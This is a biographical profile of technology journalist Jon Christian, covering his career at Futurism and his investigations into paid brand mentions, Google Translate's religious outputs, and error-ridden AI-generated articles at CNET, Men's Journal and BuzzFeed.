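# Jon Christian, technology journalist and editor at Futurism

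## Career and the path to editing Futurism

Jon Christian is an American technology journalist and an editor at Futurism, a science and technology news site in New York City. They freelanced for newspapers, magazines and websites before joining the site, where they became managing editor and then executive editor. Their best-known work is a series of stories from January 2023 about CNET, a consumer technology site that had begun using a language model to write articles on personal finance. Language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible new text. Christian showed that CNET's articles contained copied passages and basic errors.

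Much of the argument about AI in newsrooms concerns what might go wrong, but CNET, a publication readers knew, had already published AI-generated articles with errors, some of which anybody with a calculator could check. Its editors had assured readers that the articles were strictly reviewed before publication. The Desk's *CNET rolls back AI-created articles over errors*, a report from the same month, inferred that either the review was failing or the assurance was mainly there to placate critics. CNET's articles supposedly had editors, but they still count as AI-generated because the term covers any article whose text comes mainly from a language model, whether or not a person edited it afterwards.

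Christian writes in their staff biography that stories they broke for Futurism have been cited by the Washington Post, the New York Times, Bloomberg, Wired, the New Yorker, the Columbia Journalism Review, Ars Technica and New York Magazine. The list is self-reported, and a citation can be anything from a passing link to a full follow-up, so it's weak evidence of influence by itself.

### Freelance work

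Christian attended Vanderbilt University. Before joining Futurism, they wrote for outlets including the Boston Globe, Vice, Wired, Slate, the Atlantic, The Outline and Ars Technica, and did stints in farming and food service.

Much of Christian's work for Vice was for Motherboard, its technology site. The pieces listed on Christian's Vice contributor page cover a wide range of subjects, including a mechanic who rebuilds wrecked Teslas without Tesla's help, subscription boxes for doomsday preppers, and when William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* takes place. Christian doubted Gibson's own estimate of around 2035. Christian's AI coverage included a boycott in which researchers from Google, Facebook, IBM, MIT and Harvard pledged not to contribute to a new machine learning journal from Nature because it wouldn't be open access. Christian also examined why Google Translate was producing sinister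 religious prophecies.

A consumer story about a broken phone best shows how Christian worked in those years. Motherboard ran it under the headline "iPhone 7 'Loop Disease' Is an 'Epidemic'". It appeared in June 2018, according to *iPhone 7* (Milan, 2018), a post on a German site about Apple products. Christian had found Federico Cerva, a London repairer who takes on difficult jobs for other phone shops. For six months Cerva had been getting iPhone 7s and 7 Pluses, often 10 to 15 a week, in which one of the pads connecting the audio chip to the circuit board had come loose. At first the speaker button or the Voice Memos icon went grey. Later the phone could get stuck on the Apple logo while starting up.

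A second repairer, Jessa Jones of iPad Rehab in New York state, had been seeing the same problem. Cerva blamed small drops and Jones suspected repeated bending, but they agreed that the repair was to lift the audio chip and solder a short piece of wire underneath. Jones thought a good shop should be able to do it for $100 to $150. Apple said it was looking into "a very small number of reports" of microphone trouble. When Christian had questions, a spokesperson asked for the deadline and then didn't reply again before publication.

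Repairers see broken phones all day, so their counts can't be used to work out what share of iPhone 7s failed, and "epidemic" was Jones's word. Both repairers also earned money from the fault, and Cerva cheerfully told Christian that his whole business depended on Apple's design flaws. But two specialists in different countries had opened the phones and found the same loose connection, which is much stronger evidence than forum complaints. Christian later took a similar approach to the CNET articles, showing suspicious passages to experts who could explain what was wrong with them.

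Two other freelance pieces, the Google Translate story and an investigation for The Outline, are more closely related to Christian's later work. The Outline investigation was about paid brand mentions, which are references to a company that someone places in an article for money without telling readers.

### Managing editor, then executive editor

Christian's biography doesn't date their move to Futurism, but it places their work at Vice earlier. They were still writing for Vice's Motherboard in the summer of 2018, so they probably joined Futurism between then and June 2021. By that month they had a byline on one of the site's more widely read stories, "New York Times Claims Watermelons Were Found on Mars". The Times had accidentally published a dummy article while testing its publishing system. Futurism noticed, and the story went viral, as The Daily Beast recalled a month later.

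The Daily Beast called Christian managing editor in that July 2021 report, and The Desk used the same title in January 2023. Futurism's *About Us* page lists them as executive editor, at the top of the editorial list and below Foster Kamer, a content director listed under "leadership". The page looks a few years old, because it describes a site in three parts, two of them called The Byte and Neoscope, and neither name was in Futurism's menu in November 2026. So Christian most likely became executive editor after January 2023. It is less certain whether the title has changed again since, because their own biography describes their duties but doesn't give their title.

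Christian describes the job as "editing, assigning, and scouting" stories, with occasional writing. Christian spends much of the day on colleagues' reporting and commentary and tries to find time for their own reporting. Christian writes that over the past few years they have become "increasingly interested in how AI is shaping the future of media", along with the web and information generally.

This arrangement makes bylines an imperfect guide to who did what. An editor can spot a story, pick the reporter, ask for one more call to the company and rework the opening, but readers will see only the reporter's name. Crediting Christian with everything Futurism publishes about AI would be just as wrong. Christian reported the CNET stories, but other people have reported much of the site's AI coverage since then, and Christian's contribution to their work could be anything from large to imperceptible.

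### Futurism and its owners

Sources give two founding dates for Futurism. *Recurrent Ventures Acquires Futurism from Singularity University* (Hebert, 2021), a press release from the company that bought the site, traces it to a single science page on Reddit in 2014, and Recurrent's *Our Brands* still uses that year. Futurism dates its start to 2017 and a grant from the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism projects, but also mentions an infographic on a Reddit forum. It probably built a following on Reddit first, then became a company with some money. Alex Klokus and Jordan Lejuwaan founded the company. In its early years it also developed the Gravity Blanket, a weighted blanket that became a separate business when Singularity University bought Futurism in 2019.

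Singularity University, a technology business backed by Google and Deloitte, owned Futurism only briefly. Futurism's publisher, James Del, told The Daily Beast that Singularity's business model changed within two years and that Futurism then looked for a new owner. Recurrent Ventures announced the purchase on 26 July 2021. Recurrent was using investors' money to buy small, well-liked publications and had already bought 18, including Popular Science and Field & Stream.

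Christian expected the sale to help the site grow and cover science and technology more aggressively. "We're going to loosen the collar, be a little less risk-averse", they told The Daily Beast, and they talked about new audiences and a broader editorial perspective.

Futurism's tone is now informal. Tangermann (2026), in *BuzzFeed Stock in Free Fall as Pivot to AI Blows Up*, wrote that "Investors are BuzzFed up" and called BuzzFeed a "legacy content farm", a pejorative term for a site that publishes large amounts of cheap text to earn advertising or affiliate money. The article also reported that BuzzFeed's shares fell 38 percent in a morning, to $0.57, after a quarterly loss worse than analysts had expected. The headline attributes the fall to AI, but the share price alone cannot establish that, since a bad quarter may have many causes. Futurism also covers less dramatic changes in journalism.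 Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*, reported that the Wall Street Journal was letting its opinion writers use AI without requiring them to disclose it. Both stories are by Christian's colleagues, but they give a fair idea of the publication Christian helps run, where AI is now the first item in the menu.

Recurrent proved less stable than Futurism's leaders had hoped. In 2021 both Del and Kamer had cited its purchase of MEL, an admired men's lifestyle magazine, as a point in its favour. Recurrent closed MEL the next summer and laid off its editorial staff of about 15, according to Axios' *Layoffs hit Recurrent Ventures following CEO shakeup* (2023). It laid off 52 people that autumn. In November 2023 it named its third chief executive in three years and, a week later, announced more layoffs. A source told Axios that 13 people at Popular Science had lost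 their jobs and that five editorial staff remained. Axios also listed The Drive and Domino as affected. It didn't mention Futurism, but it couldn't establish the total number of cuts.

Recurrent then sold Popular Science, in a deal Debenedetti (2026) announced on 1 May 2026 in *Ziff Davis Acquires Business of Home, Domino, Dwell, and Popular Science*. Having Futurism and Popular Science "under the same roof" had been one of Recurrent's stated reasons for the 2021 purchase. Recurrent's *What we do* now lists only Futurism under science and technology, alongside groups of brands about cars, the military, home improvement and the outdoors.

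Futurism's staff page lists six people under editorial: Christian, one senior editor, two staff writers and two contributors. Futurism claims millions of readers a month. Recurrent advertises more than 30 million monthly visitors across all its brands.

### How the site makes money

Advertising pays for most of Futurism, which also earns what it calls an "occasional bit of commerce revenue" from commissions on posts that a separate, non-news team supplies. Publishers usually earn such commissions through affiliate links, which pay them when a reader clicks through and buys something or signs up for a service. The Desk, drawing on a New York Times profile of CNET's then owner, Red Ventures, reported that The Points Guy, a travel site in the same group, received $300 to $900 whenever a reader took out certain credit cards through its links.

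At those prices, a page that answers a common question about credit cards is worth a lot if it appears near the top of Google's results and very little if it doesn't. Publishers write whole categories of article mainly to attract readers who arrive this way, known as search traffic. Such an article has to match the question and rank highly, but it doesn't have to be original or well written, so it is an obvious job to give to a language model. Critics of CNET's experiment made this complaint at the time.

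The trade has since become harder. In an interview on The Rebooting Show's *Content and community*, from before the Popular Science sale, Recurrent's chief executive, Andrew Perlman, said the company had originally bought brands in subjects where articles lead naturally to purchases. Affiliate income had fallen from almost 30 percent of its revenue to about 10 percent. Perlman blamed the layout of Google's results page, which now places an AI summary and a shopping panel above the ordinary links, but insisted that Recurrent's overall traffic was up. Most of the company's revenue still came from advertising and sponsorship. These figures cover all of Recurrent, and Futurism's own mix may be quite different, particularly as it says it doesn't cover consumer gadgets.

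This puts Christian in a slightly odd position as a critic of the media business. They edit a site that relies on advertising and takes some affiliate commissions, for an owner that built its strategy partly on search, and much of their best-known reporting is about competitors with similar incentives. (The Desk called Futurism CNET's "rival" when it covered the errors.) Futurism's stated safeguard is that it publishes its news and features "entirely free of editorial interference from our parent company", which outsiders can't easily verify. They can still check the errors its stories report, such as bad arithmetic in an article, regardless of who benefits from the reporting.

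## Freelance investigations, 2017 to 2018

Before joining Futurism, Christian wrote three stories in seven months about paid brand mentions. The Outline, an online magazine, published the first on 5 December 2017.

### How paid brand mentions worked

The trade depended on contributor networks, the pools of outside writers, often unpaid, who could post on sites such as Forbes, HuffPost and Entrepreneur with little or no editing. One marketing executive wrote 164 articles for Forbes in three years and got feedback from his editor about six times, according to CJR's *Will efforts at reinvention improve contributor networks?* (2018). (CJR is the Columbia Journalism Review.)

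The Outline's *How brands secretly buy their way into Forbes, Fast Company, and HuffPost* explained how companies hired marketing agencies to pay contributors for coverage. An agency approached a writer who could already publish on a well-known site. If the writer agreed, they mentioned the client in an article on a related subject, often linking to a how-to guide on the client's site so that the reference seemed natural. Sometimes the agency supplied the whole article and the writer posted it under their own name. The agency paid the writer afterward, and a HuffPost contributor told Christian that some agencies used an employee's personal PayPal account to hide the source of the money. The client could then put the publication's logo on its website as proof of press coverage.

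The same contributor called the arrangement payola, the old word for record companies' bribes to radio DJs. He had taken money from six agencies, in amounts as small as $50 or $175. The agency ArticleHub quoted clients $1,700 for a mention on HuffPost. These figures may come from different agencies, but if they are at all typical, the agencies kept most of the money.

ArticleHub's price list covered more than a hundred publications. Mentions on lesser-known blogs cost as little as $500. A mention in Forbes cost $1,950, in Business Insider $3,000, in TechCrunch $4,500 and in the New York Times $5,000.

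Christian interviewed more than two dozen marketers, journalists and others who knew about such offers. Four contributors admitted taking money, two of them for years. Christian didn't name the four, so readers had to take their accounts on trust, but they had little reason to invent a story that could hurt them. Reporters who had turned offers down also shared their emails. One freelancer had received as many as 12 offers in a month.

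Christian's best evidence came from Marc Duquette, the chief executive of ArticleHub and a sister company, BlogDash, who apparently mistook Christian for a writer who sold mentions and asked, "How much would you charge for a brand mention?" As an example, Duquette said he would want a writer to slip Miller's newest beer into a larger article about beer. He stopped replying once Christian explained that they were reporting on the payments.

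Christian wrote that it wasn't clear whether ArticleHub could deliver everything on its list, and had no evidence that anybody at the New York Times had taken $5,000 or any other sum. The list is good evidence of what the agency was willing to advertise, but much weaker evidence about the publications on it.

### What the publications replied

The publications answered that they banned the practice. Entrepreneur's editor in chief, Jason Feifer, said the magazine had a "zero-tolerance policy" and told Christian that he had sometimes warned editors at other publications about offenders. HuffPost said it removed paid posts and banned the people who wrote them. Forbes said contributors signed a contract requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest, but its spokesperson wouldn't say how many contributors it had, whether it ever paid them, or whether an editor read their work before publication.

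Under a contract like that, writers have to report their own violations. Christian had looked up a Forbes contributor who, according to one marketer, took $1,100 for coverage. The contributor ran a PR firm, and most of his articles disappeared from Forbes within a day of Christian first viewing his page. The contributor admitted by email that he had promoted his own clients and that Forbes had acted because of a complaint. In the same email, he suggested that he and Christian "set up a partnership" and said he was "happy to explore remuneration".

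Fast Company's editor, Robert Safian, objected that nobody had contacted the magazine's editors or leadership and that The Outline had provided no proof of specific paid mentions. The Outline answered that it had sent a detailed inquiry to Fast Company's PR address the day before publication. It later described particular placements from 2013 to 2016 to Safian, but didn't publish them because they could have exposed its sources. Safian had a point about the notice, since one day is not long to look into several years of articles. Protecting the sources was reasonable, but it left readers unable to check the claim about Fast Company.

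The story spread quickly to the technology forum Slashdot and the blog Pixel Envy, and Nieman Lab (2017), which covers the news business, recommended it. The newsletter The Hustle later retold The Outline's findings, including the prices. People who work on search rankings were less surprised. Search Engine Roundtable (2017), a site for that trade, said it had covered such bribes for years. It also included a response from Google's Danny Sullivan, who wrote on Twitter that many of these deals were really about buying links to influence search rankings, and that Google might act against both buyer and seller. He added that agencies often claim relationships they don't have with sites, which is another reason to be careful with ArticleHub's list.

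### Named publicists and the end of HuffPost's network

Christian discussed links in a 2018 follow-up for The Outline, *These are the people paying journalists to promote brands in articles*. Google treats links from other sites as a sign of quality, but Forbes, Inc., Entrepreneur and HuffPost all attached a "nofollow" tag to their links, which leads most search engines to ignore them. Rob Bertholf, a search consultant, told Christian that clients often got an "as seen on" credit instead, for less than the price of a real PR campaign. Some clients may not have known that anyone had paid for the coverage.

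The follow-up also named people who made the offers. A publicist calling herself Evi Prokopi had offered Dimitar Mihov, a reporter at The Next Web, $350 for each article that mentioned a client. Mihov pretended to be tempted to find out who was behind the offer. Prokopi introduced him to the manager of a "link building service", who asked him to mention a cryptocurrency startup but did not bring up money. Prokopi replied "Please refrain from spamming me" when Christian wrote to her for comment.

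Christian also obtained an email from a self-described "blogger outreach supplier" who gave his name as Robert Gill. Gill charged $1,200 for a link in Forbes and $500 for one in HuffPost, and he listed articles where he said he had placed links. One was by a HuffPost contributor with about 150 posts. Some of her posts were already gone when Christian began reading them, and the rest disappeared within a few days. Contributors could delete their own work, so either she or HuffPost might have removed the posts, and HuffPost wouldn't say who had.

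In another case, Christian found that two HuffPost contributors with a shared byline had published three articles in half an hour, each containing a single link to a different service that writes students' essays. The links look as if they were paid for, but Christian had no record of a payment. One contributor said that he had never accepted money and that the other, who didn't reply, had posted the articles.

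While reporting the follow-up, Christian exchanged emails with a HuffPost spokesperson in a thread that included the editor in chief, Lydia Polgreen. The next day, 18 January 2018, Polgreen announced that HuffPost was closing its US contributor network. More than 100,000 people had posted there since 2005, according to Arab News' *HuffPost shutting down contributor section* (2018).

Polgreen had probably decided to end the unpaid contributor network before Christian's emails arrived. HuffPost replaced it with two paid sections, Opinion and Personal, as J-Source's *HuffPost Canada keeps unpaid bloggers* reported, and a publisher is unlikely to plan those at short notice. Her stated reason was false information online, and TheWrap's *HuffPost Ends Unpaid Contributor Program Citing Fake News Issues* quoted her description of open platforms as "cacophonous". The December story may still have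 added to the pressure. CJR wrote that contributors' unethical behaviour "helped bring down the old model", citing The Outline's reporting and a Daily Beast investigation of propaganda on HuffPost as examples.

### The Forbes contributor Jayson DeMers

BuzzFeed News published Christian's third story on the subject, *One Of The Web's Most Prolific Online Marketing Writers Has Been Promoting His Clients*, on 2 July 2018. This time Christian could name both the writer and the clients. The writer, Jayson DeMers, had published more than 700 articles for Forbes and more than 300 for Entrepreneur. He also ran AudienceBloom, a marketing company that sold brand mentions. His Forbes biography mentioned the company but not that part of its business.

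Christian compared AudienceBloom's advertising with articles by DeMers and his colleagues. Clients featured in testimonials on the company's website, and in a case study its sales staff sent out, appeared repeatedly in the articles. Christian documented more than 20 cases in which DeMers mentioned and linked to clients associated with AudienceBloom without disclosing a relationship. Christian also obtained a sales email offering a linked mention in a "premium tier" publication such as Mashable for $1,200 to $2,000, with a chance for the client to see the article before publication.

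Some of the connections were better supported than others. GetResponse, a software company, confirmed that it had once hired AudienceBloom but said it had quickly ended the relationship. DeMers and a former AudienceBloom executive had mentioned GetResponse in six articles and a product it spun off in four more. The marketer Neil Patel, whom DeMers had mentioned in 12 articles, said they were friends, denied ever paying AudienceBloom and offered to let an accountant check his records. Yet in a video on AudienceBloom's YouTube channel, Patel had said he'd been using the company for about two years and called it "cheap". The video disappeared after Christian asked about it. The story didn't prove that Patel had paid AudienceBloom, though a friendship would also have been worth disclosing.

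DeMers didn't respond to Christian's requests for comment. Forbes and Entrepreneur stopped working with DeMers. Entrepreneur took down the articles Christian had identified, while Forbes removed eight and left others up without explaining why. Inc. removed client links from some articles. None of the three published a note telling readers what had changed.

Forbes had already tried to improve its network by then. In February 2018, it announced that it would pay all 1,500 of its regular contributors at least $250 a month and cut the worst tenth every year, according to CJR. Better pay may attract better writers, but $250 a month doesn't compete well with the $2,000 an agency can charge for one mention.

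Nieman Lab (2018) recommended this story too. Om Malik, whose technology blog GigaOm had been among the first to invite guest writers, discussed it and the Outline investigation in *Guest posts gone wild* (Malik, 2018). He blamed publishers for using free posts to chase page views and expected nothing to change until advertising stopped rewarding them. Search marketers mostly made jokes, and Search Engine Roundtable (2018) collected tweets from people who found it funny that anyone was shocked.

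They were right that the practice was old, but Christian had added names, prices and examples specific enough for two large publishers to act on. Malik's pessimism has held up fairly well. *Tech publications removing content from fake authors* (Roush, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the trade publication Press Gazette asked sites to verify the credentials of four little-known authors they had published, and none could. The four had appeared in outlets including Forbes and Entrepreneur.

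### Google Translate's religious prophecies

Later in July 2018, Motherboard published Christian's story about strange output from Google Translate. Typing "dog" 19 times and translating it from Maori into English produced a message that began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and announced the return of Jesus. Repetitions of "ag", entered as Somali, produced references to cubits and "the sons of Gershon".

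Reddit users found such outputs first. Some speculated in a forum called TranslateGate that Google was drawing on private messages. Christian asked Google and two people who worked on machine translation about the outputs.

Alexander Rush, then an assistant professor at Harvard, suspected that the cause was Google's switch to neural machine translation a few years earlier. Such a system learns from large numbers of texts paired with their translations. Nearly all of those texts look like human language, so the system learns to produce fluent sentences, even when the input is nonsense and has no meaning to translate. Rush said that it could "hallucinate", a word people now use for the false statements of chatbots.

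That explained why the output was fluent but not why it was religious. Sean Colbath, a scientist at BBN Technologies, pointed out that the oddest results came from Somali, Hawaiian and Maori, which have much less translated text than English or Chinese. The Bible has been translated into many languages, so it might have made up a large part of the system's training text. Rush agreed this was possible, and Christian matched some of the Somali outputs to passages in Exodus and Numbers.

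Google spokesperson Justin Burr denied that the system used private messages and called the results "a function of inputting nonsense into the system". He wouldn't say whether Google trained it on religious texts. One translation disappeared after Motherboard sent it to Google as an example.

Google supplied the missing explanation six months later, when Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, said in The Verge's *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language* that the usual cause was a lot of religious text in the training data. For some languages, the first translated material his team had found was the Bible. If it had been legal documents, Hughes said, the same gibberish would have produced legalese.

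So Rush and Colbath had guessed correctly, though the "dog" prophecy mentions the Doomsday Clock, which dates from 1947 and isn't in the Bible. The prophecy probably also owes something to modern religious writing, which is plentiful in the data for smaller languages. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) describes an audit of a later collection of web text covering 498 languages. The auditors found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of them and of Jehovah's Witnesses material in 37.

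Boing Boing, 9to5Google and the Forward picked up the Motherboard story, with varying care. The Next Web's *Google Translate glitch predicts the second coming of Christ* credited Christian with reporting the glitch first, but also wrote that Christian suspected disgruntled Google employees. Christian had raised that only as a possibility, and had then quoted Rush, who doubted it because Google's quality filters would probably catch such tampering. Kelleher's (2018) Fortune article, *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*, credited the Reddit users.

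Google later reported progress on the underlying fault. In *Recent Advances in Google Translate*, Caswell and Liang (2020) described entering one character of Telugu, an Indian language, repeatedly. The old system had returned "Shenzhen Shenzhen Shaw International Airport", while the new one returned a long row of "sh".

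## Testing AI-written articles at CNET, Men's Journal and BuzzFeed

Gael Breton, an online marketer, was apparently the first to notice CNET's AI-generated articles, and tweeted about them in January 2023. Frank Landymore then wrote Futurism's first story about them, crediting Breton in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Titles Owned by Red Ventures Are Publishing Articles Generated by AI*. CNET had published the articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff". Readers learned of the "automation technology" only if they clicked the byline, according to The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023). Christian later checked whether the articles were any good.

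By then CNET's editor in chief, Connie Guglielmo, had defended the articles in a post on 16 January. She described about 75 articles as a test of whether the technology could help CNET's "busy staff", and said an editor with expertise in the subject had checked each one. Christian checked the article she gave as an example, "What Is Compound Interest?"

### The error check

In *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (Futurism, 2023), Christian showed that the article, which was for beginners, got several basic things wrong. In the article's first example, a saver who deposits $10,000 at 3 percent interest, compounded once a year, wrongly earns $10,300 by the end of the first year. The saver would actually earn $300, because the $10,300 balance includes the original deposit.

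The second error was the article's claim that someone who borrows $25,000 for a car at 4 percent pays a flat $1,000 in interest every year. That would be true only if the borrower never paid any of the loan back. If they repay it over five years at about $460 a month, the first payment covers $83 of interest and takes $377 off the debt, so the next month's interest is slightly lower. Interest comes to about $916 in the first year, $118 in the last and $2,625 altogether, compared with $5,000 at a flat $1,000 a year.

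Michael Dowling, a finance professor in Dublin, confirmed both errors for Christian. The loan error seems worse to me than the savings error because it hides the useful fact that paying a loan down faster saves interest.

The article also said that one-year certificates of deposit (savings accounts that penalize early withdrawal) compound only once. Christian found a Chase certificate that compounded daily and a Capital One certificate that compounded monthly.

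CNET corrected all three errors after Christian asked about them, and its staff found a fourth, which was advice that an account with a lower APR might beat one with a higher APY if it compounded more often. APR is the yearly rate before compounding, but APY already includes compounding, so the account with the higher APY pays more over a year. Vice reported that the correction was 167 words long and went up less than an hour after Guglielmo's post. CNET's spokesperson told Christian that "humans make mistakes, too" but didn't say how confident CNET was in the other articles when asked. Almost all of them soon carried a notice that CNET was reviewing them for accuracy.

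### The plagiarism check

Early the next week, Christian published a second test in Futurism, *CNET's AI Journalist Appears to Have Committed Extensive Plagiarism* (2023). It compared passages from CNET's articles with earlier ones from Forbes, The Balance, Investopedia and Bankrate, a personal finance site that Red Ventures also owned.

Some passages were paraphrases. Forbes Advisor had "Overdraft and NSF [non-sufficient funds] fees need not be the norm", and CNET's article on overdrafts had "Overdraft fees and NSF fees don't have to be a common consequence". Other passages were closer to copies. An article about sharing someone else's credit card account mentioned "a major benefit if you currently have bad credit or no credit history", 13 words that a Bankrate writer had already used in the same order.

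Christian showed examples to two academics. Jeff Schatten, a professor at Washington and Lee University who studies misconduct involving AI, found that they "clearly" amounted to plagiarism and thought a student who did this repeatedly would almost certainly face expulsion. Antony Aumann, a philosopher at Northern Michigan University, would also have considered it plagiarism if a student had done it without citing the sources. He added that scholars disagree about whether plagiarism is a kind of theft or lying.

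Some of Christian's examples are stronger evidence of copying than others. He made fun of CNET's headline "Can You Buy a Gift Card With a Credit Card?" because Forbes had run nearly the same one, but people type that question into Google, so two writers could easily choose it independently. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation for thirteen identical words in a row, or for a series of close paraphrases within one article.

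A comparison like this can show that CNET published other people's wording without credit, but not how the wording got there. A language model can memorize parts of its training text, and Christian cited 2021 research in which models sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words. But a Red Ventures executive told CNET's staff that editors could choose which websites the tool drew on, according to The Verge's *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy* (2023). The tool may have had access to the earlier articles while it was generating the new ones. An editor could also have added a borrowed sentence by hand. Christian wrote that the system seemed to reword sentences from existing articles, which fits the examples, but he inferred this from the finished text.

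### CNET's pause and audit

CNET had already paused publication of the articles by then. Its leaders told staff on Friday 20 January, and Guglielmo said of publishing the articles, "We didn't do it in secret. We did it quietly." The criticism had begun a week earlier, and The Verge had published its investigation the day before, so Christian's error check was only one of the pressures on CNET's leaders.

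Christian's work is more clearly linked to CNET's audit. CNET (2023) wrote on 25 January that it had audited all 77 articles after critics "rightly" cited one of them for factual errors, but it didn't name Futurism. The Verge reported in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories* that CNET had corrected 41 of the 77. Some corrections replaced phrases that were "not entirely original".

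By CNET's account, only a small number of the 41 articles needed substantial correction, as the one on compound interest did. The other problems included incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language. Nobody published a similar audit of CNET's human writers, so we can't tell from the figure how much worse the tool was. But it does show that the review Guglielmo had promised readers wasn't working.

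Guglielmo said that an editor hadn't used the plagiarism checker properly or that the checker had missed the copied language. Futurism's *News Site Admits AI Journalist Plagiarized and Made Stuff Up* (2023) objected that this blamed the editor instead of the AI. Guglielmo defended the project, writing that editors had produced the outlines and expanded and edited the drafts, that the articles were about 1 percent of CNET's output over the period, and that such tools could free writers for testing and reporting. CNET would resume using the tool once it was confident of preventing errors. In its later AI policy, CNET maintains that none of its stories has been written entirely by AI.

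### Red Ventures and CNET's reputation

The Verge separately investigated CNET's owner, Red Ventures, which had bought the site for $500 million in 2020. Red Ventures' business depended on search traffic and affiliate links, especially for credit cards. Current and former employees told The Verge that they sometimes couldn't tell whether a colleague or a machine had written a story on their own site. CNET had also used an older program to produce daily mortgage-rate stories for at least a year and a half. Guglielmo reasonably objected to critics who lumped the two tools together. The Associated Press had used the older kind of program for earnings reports since 2014.

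A later Verge report, *CNET pushed reporters to be more favorable to advertisers, staffers say*, contained a more serious allegation. A person who had attended a meeting about the tool said that Red Ventures' leaders "were well aware of the fact that the AI plagiarized and hallucinated". The person also said the developers had been trying to reduce plagiarism. This is one anonymous account, and CNET didn't respond when Futurism asked about it.

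*CNET Sister Site Restarts AI Articles, Immediately Publishes Idiotic Error* reported that Bankrate had published two more AI-generated articles within days of the announced pause, and then a third about a mortgage whose rate is fixed for five years and adjusts every year after that. The third article described this as a 30-year mortgage, though lenders also offer shorter terms. The error was small, and the headline overstated it. Christian's stronger criticism was that the article promoted low early payments as a way to get "more house" without explaining how much more the loan might cost later. It might not cost more if rates fell or the owner sold early, but a beginner needs to know about the risk. All three articles disappeared from the AI's author page after Christian asked about them, and Bankrate restored an older version of the mortgage article.

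In March 2023 Red Ventures laid off about 10 percent of CNET's staff. The headline of Christian and Noor Al-Sibai's *CNET Hits Staff With Layoffs After Disastrous Pivot to AI Journalism* suggests that the two events are connected, but the article says the connection "is unclear". A CNET spokesperson denied any connection in Business Insider's *CNET is laying off 10% of its staff* (2023). CNET had been through several rounds of layoffs before the AI articles became known, and no evidence has emerged that the scandal caused this round. Guglielmo left the editor's job that week to become vice president of AI content strategy.

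Wikipedia's editors, who keep a list of how far they trust various publications, downgraded CNET after long debates. The OECD, which monitors AI incidents, recorded the decision in *CNET Downgraded by Wikipedia After AI-Generated Content Scandal* (2024). The AI articles weren't the only reason for doubt. AleksandarK, in *CNET Demoted to Untrusted Sources by Wikipedia Editors Due to AI-Generated Content*, dated the decline in CNET's reputation to its purchase by Red Ventures. Red Ventures later sold CNET and its sister site ZDNet for $100 million, according to Media Survey's *CNET Sold For a Pittance; Axios Lays Off 50*.

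The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, also includes Christian's findings. *Incident 455* covers the factual errors and *Incident 457* the alleged plagiarism, and each lists Christian's story among its reports. *Incident 577* covers a later batch of Bankrate articles. An automated classification in the first two entries gives AI as the main cause, but Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in The Washington Post's article on CNET that if editors really had checked the articles thoroughly, "then this is primarily an editorial failure".

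### Men's Journal

In February 2023 Christian used the same method on medical advice. Arena Group, publisher of Men's Journal and Sports Illustrated, had just announced that it would use AI, and its chief executive, Ross Levinsohn, had told the Wall Street Journal that the aim wasn't to "crank out AI content". Christian showed Bradley Anawalt, chief of medicine at the University of Washington Medical Center, the first AI-generated article in Men's Journal, "What All Men Should Know About Low Testosterone".

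Futurism reported that Anawalt identified 18 errors in the article. It equated low blood testosterone with hypogonadism, a broader medical term, and linked diet, testosterone and psychological symptoms in ways he said the data didn't support. The article had citations and a note that the editorial team had fact-checked it.

Arena rewrote much of the article after Christian got in touch. In a new note, it admitted two inaccuracies, about "synthetic hormones" and about poor nutrition as a leading cause of low testosterone. Arena also removed a claim about the risks of milk without mentioning it in the note, and did not address many of Anawalt's other criticisms. Asked about the rest of the AI articles and any plans for more, a spokesperson answered, "Confident, yes, but no immediate plans".

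After publication, Arena sent a long rebuttal, which Futurism added to the story. Arena mainly argued that the tool had drawn only on old Men's Fitness articles, which journalists had written before Arena bought the magazines in December 2022. It therefore blamed the faults on the original reporting or the human editing, and hardly at all on how the AI found and combined the material. Arena added that experts disagree about diagnosis and treatment, and called the coverage sensational and possibly "disingenuous and misinformed". It also denied that it was replacing writers at Sports Illustrated, where it was losing 17 people and hiring 12, and said AI would never replace journalists or editors.

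Arena's point about the archive deserved more attention. If Arena was right, the article is poor evidence that its AI invented medical claims. But Arena didn't identify the old articles, so readers couldn't compare them, and its defence doesn't support the assurance that the editorial team had fact-checked the new one. Its appeal to disagreement among experts is weaker, because Arena had itself called two of the claims inaccurate. The evidence for the other errors is one physician's judgement, though he was well qualified and had held leadership positions at the Endocrine Society.

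### BuzzFeed's travel guides

BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had told CNN that using AI to produce cheap articles for search traffic would be a "depressing path". In March 2023 Al-Sibai and Christian found about 40 AI-generated travel guides on the site and compared them. Guides to Cape May, Puerto Rico, Stockholm and other places made nearly the same joke, which began with some version of "Now, I know what you're thinking". Almost every guide described a place, such as Prague or the state of Connecticut, as a "gem", usually a hidden one.

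The guides credited "Buzzy the Robot" and named a human collaborator. The collaborators worked in areas such as client partnerships and product management, not in editorial. BuzzFeed told Futurism that the guides were an experiment in letting people without a writing background contribute. It had sent staff a questionnaire about their favorite underrated destinations and fed the answers into its software, and a human editor was involved. It denied that the guides were advertisements.

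Laura Hazard Owen was less alarmed in Nieman Lab's *Are BuzzFeed's AI-generated travel articles bad in a scary new way* (2023). She agreed that the guides were bad but pointed out that much of the human-written material they competed with was bad too. She wrote that she "was basically Buzzy," except that she got paid, when she took a freelance assignment in her twenties to write about 5G. She knew nothing about the subject and assembled her articles from other people's.

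Owen's comparison is a good one, and Al-Sibai and Christian didn't really answer it. They showed that the guides were repetitive, which any reader could confirm, but they didn't compare them with ordinary travel filler or report any factual errors. They were speculating when they suggested that BuzzFeed might be testing whether AI could replace its writers. BuzzFeed lost $57.3 million in 2025, according to *BuzzFeed Nearing Bankruptcy After Disastrous Turn Toward AI*, but a few dozen travel guides from two years earlier can't explain that loss.

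### Why the errors got through

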